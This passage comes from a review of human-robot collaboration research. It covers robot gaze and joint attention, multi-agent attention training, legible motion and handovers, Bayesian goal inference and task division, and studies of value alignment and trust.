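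Staudte and Crocker used a much simpler robot, with a camera on a movable mount for a head. In their videos, it looks at objects on a table and describes them in German. A typical scene contains a cylinder, a short pink pyramid and a tall brown one, and the robot says that the cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink. A listener can't be sure which pyramid the robot means until it names the colour at the end, but it turns its camera to one of the pyramids about a second before it says "pyramid".

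In the first experiment, 48 people pressed a button to show whether each sentence was true. The robot looked at the pyramid it was about to mention, at the other one, or at neither. People answered about 150 milliseconds sooner when its gaze matched its words than when it looked at neither. When it looked at the wrong pyramid, they seemed to answer more slowly, by about 190 milliseconds for true sentences and 50 for false ones, but overall this slowdown was not statistically significant. People began to follow the robot's gaze while the camera was still moving. They had little reason to do this as a deliberate strategy, because the gaze matched the words in only just over half of all trials.

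People might follow a moving camera just because movement attracts the eye. To find out whether they also took the movement as a sign of what the robot meant, Staudte and Crocker asked another 36 people to correct the robot's mistakes aloud, with no time limit. If the robot wrongly said that the cylinder was taller than the brown pyramid, a person could change "taller" to "shorter" or "brown" to "pink". The odds of people mentioning the pink pyramid were about ten times higher when the robot had looked at it than when it had looked at the brown one.

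Most of that difference came from gaze that agreed with the robot's words. Compared with neutral gaze, a look at the pink pyramid raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.7, and people still preferred to keep the colour the robot had named. But gaze sometimes overrode speech. In 21 of 144 trials, people "corrected" a true sentence after the robot had looked at the wrong object. This happened only once with neutral gaze.

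This is good evidence that people treat a robot's gaze as a clue to what it is talking about. But the robot in a video cannot see its audience, so it cannot meet Carpenter's definition of joint attention. Staudte and Crocker also acknowledge that other cues, such as arrows, might have similar effects.

### When gaze makes no difference

Other experiments have found weaker effects of robot gaze. In *Robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention*, Admoni, Bank and colleagues (2011) measured how quickly people identified a target after seeing a human face, a drawing of a face, an arrow or one of two robots. People could tell which direction each cue indicated, but the robots did not shift people's attention automatically as the other cues did.

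Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (July 2026) studied gaze during live conversation in *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*. Ten people played a word game with NAO, a small humanoid robot that used a language model to talk. An experimenter gave a clue such as "Colorful, 3", and the person and the robot discussed which three words on a board it might refer to. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and played one round in which NAO looked mostly at their face and one in which it looked mostly at the board.

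When NAO proposed a word, people took an average of 1,383 milliseconds to first look at it if NAO mostly watched them, and 1,378 if it mostly watched the board. Rüppel and colleagues also examined whether people looked at NAO when they wanted it to confirm an idea. In the last fifth of what they said, people spent 26.7 per cent of the time looking at NAO if they were asking for confirmation and 20.8 per cent if they were not. The effect size was medium (d = 0.58), but with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

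The most likely reason the results differ is that the robots' gaze gave people different amounts of information. The robot in the pyramid videos looked at one of two pyramids before naming it, which gave people up to one bit of information. NAO looked towards a board that held all the words, so its gaze did little to narrow them down. It also said the word aloud, and after that people only had to find it. Many probably had to scan the board because they did not remember where the word was. In Huang and Thomaz's experiment, by contrast, Simon's gaze was often the only sign that the robot had learned a label.

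Task load may also have played a part. The word game is demanding, none of the players was a native English speaker, and the words they needed were on the board, so they had good reason to keep looking at it. The study also had only ten participants, and the times varied so much, with standard deviations of well over a second, that it could easily have missed an effect of 150 milliseconds. The result is therefore weak evidence that robot gaze has no effect in such games, and no evidence about a robot that looks at the exact word before saying it.

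### Agents trained to share attention

Simulated agents make it possible to measure attention exactly. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, trained neural networks that produce an attention map, which shows how much weight an agent gives to each part of the scene. They then rewarded the agents for having similar maps:

total reward = reward from the task − β × difference between the attention maps

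Here, β sets how much the agents gain from matching their attention maps and is unrelated to human rationality. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the maps and is zero when they are identical. If one agent divides its attention 90 to 10 between two objects and its partner divides it 10 to 90, the divergence is 0.37. If the partner instead divides it 70 to 30, the divergence is 0.03.

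In one of their games, an agent can collect berries worth 1 point each, or two agents can catch a stag together and earn 5 points each. Agents that explore at random rarely approach the stag at the same moment, so they seldom find out it is worth catching. Only the agents with the attention reward learned to hunt it. They also did better at choosing a place to meet, and novices that trained beside an expert learned a six-step task faster. The reward did not help in a game where agents had to collect the same colour of coin as their partners. That game had no penalty for a wrong coin, so agents could do well by attending to whatever was nearest.

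These agents trained together. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) object in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that two agents trained this way can learn to attend to the same arbitrary spot as a private signal. A new partner would not understand the signal, just as a robot with the reversed convention in the paperclip game would misread an ordinary human.

Benintendi and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five. They can point at cards for seven steps before each chooses privately. Agents trained with Lee and colleagues' method always matched their training partner but did no better than chance with an agent from a separate training run. A standard remedy is to shuffle the colours and positions separately for each agent during training, so that no pair can settle on a rule such as "always pick green".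 This prevents such rules but leaves the agents nothing to agree on, so they match only by chance even with their training partners.

The researchers' own method, MATE (October 2026), keeps the shuffling and adds two things. First, each agent receives its partner's latest attention map, and training pushes it to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. Second, MATE ties attention to things any partner can recognise, such as cards or apples, rather than empty background. When the researchers removed any one of these three parts, agents matched unfamiliar partners only by chance.

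They also tried MATE in a game where two agents have to collect apples together within 50 steps, and in a version of *Overcooked* where only one agent knows the recipe. The table compares it with standard training, and higher scores are better:

| Game | Standard, training partner | Standard, unfamiliar partner | MATE, training partner | MATE, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
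| Apples | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 168 | 104 | 143 | 132 |

The card result is convincing because the agents had no other way to learn which card to pick. The cooking task is closer to the problem of learning a person's goal, since one agent has to infer the dish from the other's actions, but its result is weaker. The best rival method scored 125 (standard error 14) with unfamiliar partners, so MATE's lead could be due to chance. The agents' views also overlapped only about two thirds of the time, which limited how much shared attention could help.

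An "unfamiliar partner" here is a separately trained copy of the same program. It produces the same kind of attention map and sends it directly to its partner. People don't send attention maps, so a robot would have to estimate a cook's attention from the cook's head and eyes, and the cook would have to work out what the robot is attending to. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people.

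### What attention tells a robot about a goal

A robot can better interpret a person's inaction if it knows what the person has noticed. In the earlier example of the robot hurrying with a tray of glasses, a cook who likes speed leaves the off switch alone 73 per cent of the time and a worried cook 12 per cent. If the cook watches and does nothing, a robot that started with even odds should be 14 per cent sure that the cook is worried. But if the cook had their back turned, doing nothing was not a choice, and the robot should stay at 50 per cent. The robot can check for joint attention to decide which calculation applies. The same check helps when the robot asks a question and gets no answer.

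Gaze also narrows down which object a person means. Suppose there are six things on the counter, including tomatoes, and the cook says "Could you deal with that?" If the cook looks at the intended object 75 per cent of the time and at each of the others 5 per cent of the time, one look at the tomatoes raises the probability that the cook means them from 17 to 75 per cent.

The cook's look at the tomatoes does not show the robot what to do with them. The cook may want them in the sauce or back in the fridge, and would look at them either way. If the look is equally likely under both goals, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however accurately the robot measures the cook's gaze.

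Tomasello and Carpenter describe the same gap in infants. If an adult suddenly points at a bucket, an infant can't know whether the adult means its colour, its material or what is inside. But 14-month-olds playing a hiding game with the adult use that shared game to infer that the toy is in the bucket. Apes follow the pointing gesture to the bucket but do not draw that conclusion. A robot that has been making tomato sauce with the cook likewise has good reason to start chopping, but one that has just come into the kitchen should ask.

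## Coordination in shared tasks

A robot that starts chopping at the right moment should save the cook time and trouble. To find out whether it does, researchers usually measure one or more of the following:

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | How long the pair takes to finish | Whether the person worked harder, or got a result they did not want |
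| Idle time | How long one partner waits for the other | Whether a busy partner was doing anything useful |
| Errors | Actions that break the rules of the task | Mistakes that the rules do not cover |
| Trust ratings | How far people say they rely on the robot | Whether the robot deserves it |

Suppose a cook has not decided on a sauce, and the robot starts making red sauce without asking. Dinner is ready in 25 minutes instead of 30, nobody waits, nothing burns, and the cook rates the robot highly. All four measures improve, even if the cook would have enjoyed white sauce more.

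### How people signal a goal to each other

People often help a partner by making their own movements easier to interpret. *Joint Action*, a review of research on how people act together, calls this sensorimotor communication. For example, a person moving a sofa with a partner can push it in a way that also shows the partner which way to turn.

Maisto and colleagues write that their maze with two buttons closely mimics the setting of an earlier human study, but the study they cite, *What should I do next?* (Pezzulo and Dindo, 2011), describes a different task, the Tower Game. A person and a computer build a tower of coloured blocks together, and only the person knows the pattern, such as alternating red and blue. Pezzulo and Dindo found that people took their partner's uncertainty into account when they signalled. In a later talk, *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social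 interactions*, Pezzulo and Vesper (2016) summarised the result as people signalling only when it would inform their partner.

This supports the way the leader behaves in the maze model. It is weaker evidence for the model's other main result, in which two undecided agents settle on a goal, because the person in the Tower Game always knew the goal. The computer partner also ran Pezzulo and Dindo's own model of joint action, so the game does not show how two people would respond to each other.

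Other experiments did pair people. In one by Sacheli and colleagues (2013), which Pezzulo and Vesper describe, two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. The leader knew where to grasp it, but the follower knew only whether to copy the leader's movement or make the opposite one, and so had to infer the leader's target from the movement. Leaders changed how they moved to make the target clearer. According to *Joint Action*, leaders in such tasks exaggerate how high they raise the wrist and how wide they open the hand.

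Candidi and colleagues (2015) studied how signalling changes over 552 trials. The leader made movements in groups of three that followed a rule, such as up, down, up. A follower who had learned the rules could predict the third movement but not the first two. Leaders adjusted their signals based on earlier trials, while followers relied more on the current movement.

Signalling takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the partner gains enough from it. *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (2015) models this as a game in which two people each control one dimension of a movement. One of them knows where a hidden target is and can reveal it only through actions that take effort. That person has a reason to make the effort if they care about the pair's result, and not just about their own effort.

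### Legible and predictable motion

A robot can help people infer its goal by the way it moves. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early in the movement.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for either the salt or the pepper, which stand side by side. An observer thinks the arm will start with a straight reach 60 per cent of the time if it wants the salt and 40 per cent if it wants the pepper. It will start with a wide curve to the salt's side 10 per cent of the time if it wants the salt and 1 per cent if it wants the pepper. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives:

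| Start of the movement | Probability if the goal is salt | Observer's belief in salt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | 60% |
| Wide curve | 10% | 91% |

The straight reach is more predictable, but the curve is more legible. The curve is also longer, so the robot gives up some efficiency to inform its partner, as the leader does in the maze.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan et al., 2015) tested this with people. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Motion that reached the goal and avoided collisions, but ignored what an observer would infer, could harm coordination and made people think less of the collaboration. The advantage of legible motion should depend on whether the person can use the early information. For example, a cook who has to wait for the salt anyway gains little from knowing sooner that it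 is coming.

### What people read from a robot arm

Handing over an object is a good test of early information, because the receiver has to reach the right place at the right time. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) studied this in virtual reality. People used a hand-held tool with a virtual magnet on its tip to take a small peg from a simulated robot arm, then put the peg down in front of them.

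In the first experiment, 24 people worked with four versions of the robot:

- The robot moved first, along a smooth path lasting one second.
- The robot waited until the person had moved one centimetre, then followed the same kind of path.
- The robot matched its timing to the person's movement but chose the place itself.
- The robot matched both the timing and the place, so it brought the peg to wherever the person was reaching.

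When the robot moved first, people started earlier than when it waited for them. They also made shorter, straighter movements than with the second and third versions. The differences were large, with the version of the robot accounting for 58 per cent of the variation in movement time that remained after allowing for general differences between people (partial η² = 0.58). The fourth version did about as well as the robot that moved first.

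The results make sense given how each version dealt with uncertainty about where the peg would go. In the first three versions, the robot could bring the peg to any of four positions, and a robot that moved first revealed its choice early. In the fourth, the person chose the position and so already knew it. A robot can therefore make coordination easier by showing its own goal early or by adopting the person's. However, everyone tried the fourth version last, so practice may explain part of its success.

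A second experiment varied the robot's speed along the path. People brought the tool closer to the peg, and attached it faster, when the robot sped up and slowed down either once, as a human arm does, or twice. They did worse when it moved at a constant speed or kept accelerating until it stopped. Moving in two bursts is not very human, so Keenan and Dessing suggest that the benefit may come from slowing down before the handover. Glasauer and colleagues (2010) had found that people reacted sooner to a robot that moved smoothly like a person, but that result does not show whether the human-like motion or the slowing down helped.

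In the third experiment, the robot had to turn the peg while bringing it forward, and people could take it only if they held the tool at nearly the same angle. People took longer to reach the peg and picked it up less often when the robot left the turn until the second half of its movement than when it turned the peg beforehand or throughout the movement. Keenan and Dessing attribute this to people learning the required angle too late. The late turn was also twice as fast as one spread over the whole movement, which may itself have made the peg harder to take.

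Success rates can depend on which participants researchers exclude. Keenan and Dessing report excluding five people who missed the peg in more than half of the trials in the second or third experiment. They also report a sample of 24, and their statistics are for 24 people, so it is unclear whether the exclusions affected the results. If they did, the success rates leave out the people who found the robot hardest to work with.

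The robot's appearance also affected how easily people worked with it. In a further experiment with 19 people, either a robot arm or a human figure presented the peg, which followed the same recorded paths in both cases. People took longer and moved less directly with the robot arm. People in virtual reality cannot feel the object or bump into the arm, so all these results need checking with a physical robot.

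### Inferring the person's goal and swapping roles

The handover robots made their own goals easier to infer. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), the robot instead inferred the person's goal. It used Bayesian inference to predict the person's next goal from a movement still under way, and then changed its own plan. In the cupboard example, a robot with β = 2 assigns a 98 per cent probability to the cook wanting pasta after the cook has taken two steps. If the cupboard is six steps away, the robot can start filling a pan four steps before the cook gets there.

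Teams did better, in measured performance and in people's ratings, when the robot combined goal inference with replanning. People noticed the differences between the robots and preferred one that adapted to them. The experiment gives good evidence that goal inference can help when the possible goals are known and the person's movements distinguish them. It does not test what happens when the person has a goal the robot has not been given.

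A robot can also learn about its partner by doing the partner's job. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah (2013) had people and robots repeatedly swap roles while practising a task of placing and drilling screws. The person could show the robot what to do by taking its role, and could see how the robot expected a partner to behave when it took the person's role. Other participants trained the robot by rewarding or punishing its actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

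The experiment had 36 participants. After cross-training, the human and the robot moved simultaneously for 71 per cent longer, and the human spent 41 per cent less time idle. Participants also trusted the robot more. But the two methods gave the robot different evidence. A person who takes the robot's role shows it what to do, while a reward indicates only whether an action was good. Some of the improvement may therefore come from demonstrations rather than swapping roles.

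### Deciding who does what

Partners who know their shared goal still have to divide the work. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2021) proposes Bayesian Delegation, in which each agent keeps a belief about how the pair has divided the subtasks, including the possibility that both are working on the same one. The agent updates this belief based on how likely its partner's last action would be under each division. It then does its own part in the division it considers most likely.

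Suppose a cook and a robot have to chop tomatoes and fetch plates. The robot at first favours the two divisions of labour in which they do different jobs. The cook then steps towards the tomatoes. As in the cupboard example, the cook does this with probability 0.88 if chopping is their job and 0.12 otherwise.

| Cook's job | Robot's job | Belief before the step | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
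| Chop | Plates | 40% | 70% |
| Plates | Chop | 40% | 10% |
| Chop | Chop | 10% | 18% |
| Plates | Plates | 10% | 2% |

The robot fetches the plates. If the cook also turns back for them, the robot can revise its belief and start chopping without an order.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulated kitchens based on *Overcooked*. Agents that used it with one another did better than agents using the alternatives, and they also coordinated well with other kinds of agent they had not met before. In a separate experiment, the method's inferences about agents' intentions were similar to those of people who watched the agents. Because these people only observed, the experiment does not show whether people would cook faster with the method.

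### Does matching a person's values raise trust?

People working on the same task may have different priorities. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether a robot should adopt its partner's priorities. Across two experiments, 54 people each played a soldier searching a town for gunmen. At each building, the person received an estimate of the danger and a recommendation on whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health.

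The reward is a weighted sum of lost health and lost time, and people could decide for themselves how much each mattered. The researchers compared three ways of making recommendations:

- The robot assumed that the person had the same weights as it did.
- The robot learned the person's weights and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but still recommended what was best under its own.
- The robot learned the person's weights and adopted them.

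The learning method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with an allowance for trust. If t is the person's trust in the robot, between 0 and 1, and q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action by themselves, then

P(person follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t)q

The formula implies that trust makes agreement less informative. Suppose the robot recommends the armoured robot. On their own, a cautious person would use it 90 per cent of the time and a hurried person 20 per cent. If the robot starts with even odds on which type the person is, and the person accepts, the robot should be 82 per cent sure that the person is cautious when t = 0, but only 54 per cent sure when t = 0.8. A refusal makes it 89 per cent sure that the person is hurried in both cases. A robot with a very trusting partner therefore learns mostly from the partner's few refusals.

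In the first experiment, the robot's initial belief came from data on earlier participants. Adopting the person's weights had no apparent benefit for trust or team performance, possibly because a good estimate of what most people want left little to gain from adjusting to each person. In the second experiment, the robot started with all weights equally likely. When it adopted people's weights, they trusted it more, agreed with it more, and thought it performed better, but measured team performance stayed the same.

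That last result could mean that people only felt better served, or that the measure missed the benefit. One person may gladly lose health to save time while another does the reverse, so a single score for the whole group cannot show whether each person got what they wanted.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used simulated people to find out when a mismatch matters. It reduced trust when the overall danger was high, but had little effect when it was low. A calculation with their reward function suggests why. They set the loss from meeting a gunman unprotected at 10 and the loss of time from using the armoured robot at 10, before weighting. The table shows the expected cost for a person who gives health a weight of 0.8 and one who gives it 0.3:

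| Weight on health | Armoured robot | Unprotected, 10% danger | Unprotected, 90% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

When the chance of danger is 10 per cent, both do better to go in unprotected, so both sets of weights lead to the same advice. At 90 per cent, only the first should use the armoured robot. If most buildings are safe, a robot with the wrong values will still usually give the right advice.

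Matching values did not guarantee trust either. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low. Suppose the robot rightly recommends protection because there is a 20 per cent chance of a gunman. Four times out of five the building is empty, and the person sees only the wasted time. The simulated people judged the advice by its outcome, even though the robot had based it on probabilities. A real person who understood the odds might be more forgiving.

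Bhat and colleagues also tested a high-risk version of the task with people. Matching values again helped trust and perceived performance when the robot had no good initial estimate. The study comes from the same group as the 2023 paper and uses the same kind of task, so it adds little independent support.

Learning can also go in both directions. Yuan and colleagues' *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (2022) studied a person who supervised a group of robots and was given the true reward function. As Bhat, Shi and colleagues describe the study, the robots learned that function from the person's corrections, while the person learned what the robots currently believed and corrected them accordingly. This is close to the teaching that CIRL describes. But because the person knew the reward function from the start, the study does not show how well people can teach values they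 are still working out.

### What the experiments leave untested

Most of these tasks last from a few seconds to a few minutes, and people have little time to get used to the robot. Someone who enjoys a robot's initiative for ten minutes may resent it after a month. People could also form habits. A cook might start to exaggerate every movement for the robot's benefit, or stop checking its work.

Most of the tasks also have few possible goals. Keenan and Dessing's arm went to one of four positions, and the robot that Bhat, Shi and colleagues tested had to learn only one number, because the two weights add up to 1. The human study of AssistanceZero allowed vastly more goals, but gave each person a blueprint. In none of these tasks does a person start with a vague goal and form a preference along the way, as a cook might who wants to make something Italian.

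Hardly any studies have directly compared CIRL-style and active inference robots with the same people. Maisto and colleagues report that their simulated pairs' success rate rises from 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent within a few trials, but comparing that figure with results from a CIRL cooking game would reveal little, because the tasks, partners and definitions of success all differ.

A fair test would give both robots the same list of dinners, the same sensors and the same time to plan, and have each person cook with both in varying order. Some cooks would know what they wanted and others would not. Besides the usual times and ratings, the researchers would record each cook's preferences before the robot moved and again the next day. This would show whether a robot that reached agreement quickly had learned the cook's preferences or changed them. The same records would help evaluate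 robots that use their gaze to direct attention or their actions to make people reveal a goal.
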